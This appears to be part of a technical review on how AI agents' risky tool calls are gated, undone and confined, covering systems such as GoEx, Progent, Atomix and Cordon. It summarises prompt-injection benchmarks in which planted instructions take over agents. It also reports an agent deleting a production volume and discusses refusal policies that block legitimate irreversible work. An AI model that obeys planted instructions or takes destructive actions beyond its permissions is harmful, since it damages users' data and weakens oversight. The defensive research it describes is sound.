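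The compromise requires a reliable way to tell which calls are risky. Labels can be missing or wrong, and a model that reads tool descriptions also makes mistakes. In a separate test, Yan used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort 120 tools by their possible consequences. If a user had prohibited a whole category, such as deletion, the system would have failed to block 14% of the tools in it. A host can reduce this risk by always asking the user before running any tool on a short list of known destructive ones, whatever the model decides, and by naming the database and the call's effect when it asks.

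Asking for approval also works only if someone is there to answer. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without a user present, it refused the test deletion because nobody could approve it. Crush, another coding agent, asks before nearly every MCP call when a user is present but approves calls automatically when it runs unattended. A developer who tests a task in Crush and then schedules it to run overnight would lose the approval step without changing any approval setting.

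## Limiting and undoing damage

An approval step asks a person to judge a call before it runs, when its effects may be hard to predict. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by some of the researchers behind Gorilla, proposes that people judge the result afterwards instead. This is safe only if the person can undo a bad result or the agent can't do much harm. The GoEx software therefore combines undo with "damage confinement", which means limiting what the agent can reach. The researchers published the design and code but no experiments, so the evidence on how well these ideas work comes from later systems.

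Rollback is still rare in such systems. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) counts 27 works out of 435 with any form of rollback. Even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

### How GoEx reverses a call

For web APIs, GoEx keeps a table that pairs each call with the call that undoes it. If a call isn't in the table, a language model writes the undo call, and GoEx records whether the undo worked so that the model is "wrong at most once". Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know how to undo.

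Suppose an agent posts a message in a team's chat channel:

```http
POST /channels/launch/messages

{"text": "The launch is on Friday."}
```

The service replies with the new message's ID, `m-881`. The reverse call is:

```http
DELETE /channels/launch/messages/m-881
```

The ID doesn't exist until the service has created the message, so the table can hold only a pattern for the reverse call, and the host has to save the response to complete it. Patil and colleagues warn that pairing "send message" with "delete message" isn't enough, because a delete function may also take the number of messages to delete. If the model instead wrote a call that deletes the latest message in the channel, it would delete a colleague's message whenever the colleague had posted in the meantime.

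Undoing a post also requires a token that permits deletion, so an agent that may only post can't undo its own posts. The host could instead hold the deletion permission itself and use it to delete only posts whose IDs it has saved.

GoEx offers two methods for undoing database changes. In the first, the model writes a reverse operation, which GoEx tests on a small mock database that the model also writes. The reverse operation can't always restore overwritten data, because the model sees only the original operation and the database's structure. If the operation set every price to $10, neither of these contains the old prices. The second method uses a database transaction, in which the database holds the changes until the user accepts them or rolls them back. Rolling back is reliable, but other users may have to wait until the transaction ends.

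GoEx can undo changes to files by saving versions with Git, which covers only the folder Git tracks, or by having the model write a reverse command and test it on a copy of the folder.

### Where undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without another person's help.
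- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

An agent can't fully undo sending an email or briefly making a private file public, because anyone who has read the contents will still know them after the email is deleted or the file is hidden. Reversing a payment is often difficult too, because the recipient may have to agree to return the money. Even a full refund can leave a fee or a missed deadline behind. Waghmare and Sufi call this compensation rather than restoration, since the result is acceptable but not the same as before.

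An undo can also work as designed and still erase another writer's changes. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

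Git had a similar problem. The undo command steps back by one commit (a saved set of changes), so after a contributor added their own commit, the command removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These were small experiments with artificial files, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

Logging an agent's actions doesn't by itself make it possible to undo them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a journal that recorded each call but had no reverse calls and no way to check the service. When the service had made a change but the confirmation was lost, two small Llama models using the journal recovered in 43.9% of the runs they could complete without a fault, compared with 42.8% when they simply retried.

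The results were worse when a fault interrupted a change halfway through. On four workflows with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the journal, plain retries and idempotency keys on each call recovered nothing. Checking the service's state first recovered 26%, all on one cloud workflow where the agent's software could detect the half-finished work.

### Credentials limited by operation, environment and time

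When an action can't be undone, GoEx limits the agent's access instead. It stores the user's keys in a local vault and releases only those for services that the user's request mentions. A request about Slack releases the Slack key but not the bank's. GoEx finds these mentions with a simple text match, so a request to leave the bank account alone might also release the bank's key. The method also doesn't limit what the agent does within the services it can use.

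A narrower credential limits the operation, the environment and the time. Suppose an agent has to add a web domain in a staging environment:

1. The developer lists the operations the task needs, in this case viewing and adding domains.
2. The service issues a token that permits only those operations, only in staging, and expires after an hour.
3. The host attaches the token to the agent's calls and keeps all other credentials out of files the agent can read.
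4. The service checks every call against the token's limits.

Either the operation limit or the environment limit would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. An expiry date would have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it. But a developer can only use the limits the service offers, and Railway's tokens had no operation limit.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that someone's permission should be checked at each call instead of once at the start. A host can do this itself when the service doesn't. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that does this with rules about tool names and arguments. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

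1. A model reads the user's request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
2. Before each call, a program compares the tool and its arguments with the rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. The email asks for a summary of recent messages in Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack.
4. A logic solver checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones didn't. If they do, the change needs approval. If they only narrow the agent's permissions, it takes effect at once.

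A planted instruction might lead the model to propose a rule that forwards the inbox to a stranger, but the model can't put that rule into effect by itself.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions to take over the agent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed its ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, 6% of the rule changes needed approval. A simulated approver accepted all of them, so the protection in these tests came from the rules, not the approver's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the AgentDojo attacks without Progent, and adding Progent lowered their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

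These tests measure resistance to attackers, and the agent's own mistakes can be harder to block. If the task requires deleting a volume and the rule accepts any volume's ID, Progent will let the agent delete the wrong one. Progent also can't check calls that don't pass through it, such as calls to the host's built-in tools when Progent runs as a separate proxy.

### Previews

A preview, or dry run, shows what a call would do without doing it:

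1. The host sends the request in preview mode.
2. The service checks the caller's permissions and works out the effect, but changes nothing.
3. The host shows the effect to a person, for example "Deletes one production volume and its backups".
4. If the person agrees, the host sends the real request.

Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, already offer dry runs that test whether a call would succeed. Patil and colleagues suggest extending them to show the state the call would produce. Such a preview would have helped with the PocketOS call, whose volume ID didn't show which environment the volume belonged to. The researchers didn't measure the overhead, but each preview takes at least one extra request and someone's time to read it.

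The data can change between the preview and the real call, so a service can tie the approval to the version of the data in the preview and refuse the call if that version is out of date. A more serious danger is that a service with no preview mode may ignore `dry_run=true` in a delete request and delete the data. The agent should use preview mode only where the current documentation lists it, and the host should never treat a call with a guessed preview parameter as a harmless read.

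### Delayed deletion

A service can also accept a deletion immediately and erase the data later:

1. The service hides the record and stops using it, but keeps the data.
2. It tells the owner, and includes a way to restore the record.
3. It erases the data if nobody restores it within a fixed period.

Railway delays permanent deletion for 48 hours, and it extended this delay to its API after the PocketOS deletion. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Permanent erasure must also require a separate permission that the agent doesn't have. Otherwise, an agent trying to free up space could delete the data and then erase the recoverable copy.

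Delayed deletion alone doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) is a design for a command shell that takes instructions in ordinary language and lets users recover both deleted and overwritten files. Each command changes the real files straight away, so other programs see the new versions, but NaSh saves the old version of everything the command changed. The user can later restore one file or all of them. The saved copies take up disk space, and NaSh can discard the oldest when space runs low. Gyawali and colleagues report no measurements. They point out that undoing one command can break a later one, for instance when a user removes a software package that a newer package needs.

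### Actions that complete or fail together

Undoing one call may leave a task in a worse state than before, such as a hotel booking without a flight. *Atomix* and *Cordon* borrow the idea of a transaction from databases and apply it to a whole group of tool calls. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation:

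1. Adapters, which are short pieces of code around each tool, record what each call affects and whether it is reversible.
2. The reservations run immediately because the agent can cancel them. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the group and waits for any earlier work on the same bookings.
4. If everything succeeded, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final.
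5. If something failed, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The method was tested on 500 emails that the agent should not send because a step had failed, timed out or become outdated. The table shows how many went out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reverse calls after a failure | 400 |
| Return the agent to a checkpoint and continue | 200 |
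| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails the agent was supposed to send. Two other methods that hold emails back also stopped every invalid one, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with Atomix's 17.

Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo its actions in the world. The agent may send an email twice, for example, because it forgets that it sent the first one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes this distinction central to its theory of agents. Checkpoints still did about as well as Atomix at recovering from ordinary faults. In a test with GPT-4.1 on simulated retail tasks, with faults in 30% of calls, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoints finished 16. The other methods finished at most 7% of the tasks.

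Atomix depends on the developer putting each tool in the right category, as the last row shows. It also can't guarantee that two emails go out together, because the second may fail after the first has been sent. An agent can't receive a reply to an email that Atomix is still holding, so a task that requires a conversation has to be split into several groups.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole task before anything takes effect. It runs file changes on a copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to delete files. A check of the command alone would have allowed it, but Cordon counted the files that had disappeared from the copy and stopped the task.

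In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, while checks modelled on existing products stopped it in 14. The comparison favours Cordon, because the researchers built the workflows around risks that single-step checks tend to miss. On samples of ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

When a person approved everything, the average risky workflow took 23% longer with Cordon than without it (31.4 seconds versus 25.6), including the wait for approval. Cordon undid the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue its work in all 15 trials. After a standard Git restore, it couldn't continue in any of them, because new files that Git wasn't tracking stayed behind.

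### Undo information from the API

An agent with GoEx may have to guess how to reverse a call, although the service's developers probably know. Gyawali and colleagues propose that they write an undo routine for each operation and that the API return an "undo context" with every response. They don't fix a format, but a booking service might return this:

```json
{"booking": "B-204",
 "undo": {"call": "cancel_booking",
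          "arguments": {"booking": "B-204"},
          "deadline": "2026-12-06T18:00:00Z",
          "not_refunded": "$15 booking fee"}}
```

The host can save this and cancel the right booking without a model writing anything. A travel service that calls other services combines their limits. If the airline allows cancellation for 24 hours and the hotel for 6, the travel service returns a deadline of 6 hours, because the agent can't undo the whole trip after that.

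This proposal is also untested, and it requires work from every service. A timeout would lose the undo context along with the rest of the response, though a service that accepts idempotency keys could return it again on a retry. The undo context also arrives after the action, but the host has to check whether an undo exists before it can decide whether to ask a person first, so the documentation should include the same details.

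### When to ask first

A host could refuse every call that it can't reverse, but this blocks a lot of legitimate work, including irreversible actions that customers sometimes want. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that looks up how to reverse each call and refuses the call if no good enough reverse exists. Across six models and three areas of customer service, average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and area. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. These scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, so some refusals that lowered the scores may also have made the system safer.

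A simple rule weighs the risk against the interruption. It is an illustration and not a result from any of these studies. Ask first when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the call is wrong, $L$ is the loss that would remain after any recovery, and $c$ is the cost of asking. Undo lowers $L$. If the full loss is $V$, undo works with probability $q$, and restoring things costs $R$, then

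$$L = (1-q)V + qR$$

Suppose asking costs $1 of somebody's time. The other figures below are also invented.

| Call | Chance of error | Full loss | Expected loss without undo | Undo | Expected loss with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public record | 2% | $1 | $0.02 | Not needed | – |
| Save a draft email | 10% | $2 | $0.20 | Not needed | – |
| Delete a folder of old reports | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | Works 99% of the time, costs $20 | $0.40 |
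| Transfer $5,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25 | Works 50% of the time, costs $50 | $12.63 |

The agent can read the record and save the draft without asking. It should ask before deleting the folder if the deletion is permanent, but not if the service keeps the files for a while. It should also ask before making the transfer, and a way to recall transfers would change that only if it worked about 97% of the time. Undo also isn't enough when the possible loss is very large. For a production database worth $1 million, a 1% chance of error and an undo that works 99% of the time still leave an expected loss of at least $100.

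The rule assumes that asking a person always prevents the mistake. If people catch only a share $h$ of bad calls, asking is worth $h \times p \times L$. With the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, asking about the permanent folder deletion is worth $2.72 instead of $20. $p$ is the hardest number to estimate, because a model that has misread the documentation may still be confident in its call.

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls by how well someone could recover from them, so they don't need to estimate $p$. Under their suggested policy, an agent acts freely if a call changes nothing, and notifies the user after acting if it can restore the earlier state. If it could only compensate for a mistake, it asks or stays within an agreed budget. It asks every time if recovery is hard, and never acts on its own if recovery is impossible.

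They applied a version of this policy to 1,209 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ordinary tasks. It would have produced 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 for a policy of asking before every write. Their version includes an extra check on calls that could leak data, but removing most of that check's effect only lowered the count to 1,891. Saving a copy before the agent added text to a file would have avoided only one question.

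One reason may be that few actions are fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally class 31 of the 536 MCP tools in their catalogue as restorable and 115 as irreversible. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI help and chose the same class for only 75. The classes often differed because the answer depended on who might see the change or who could reverse it.
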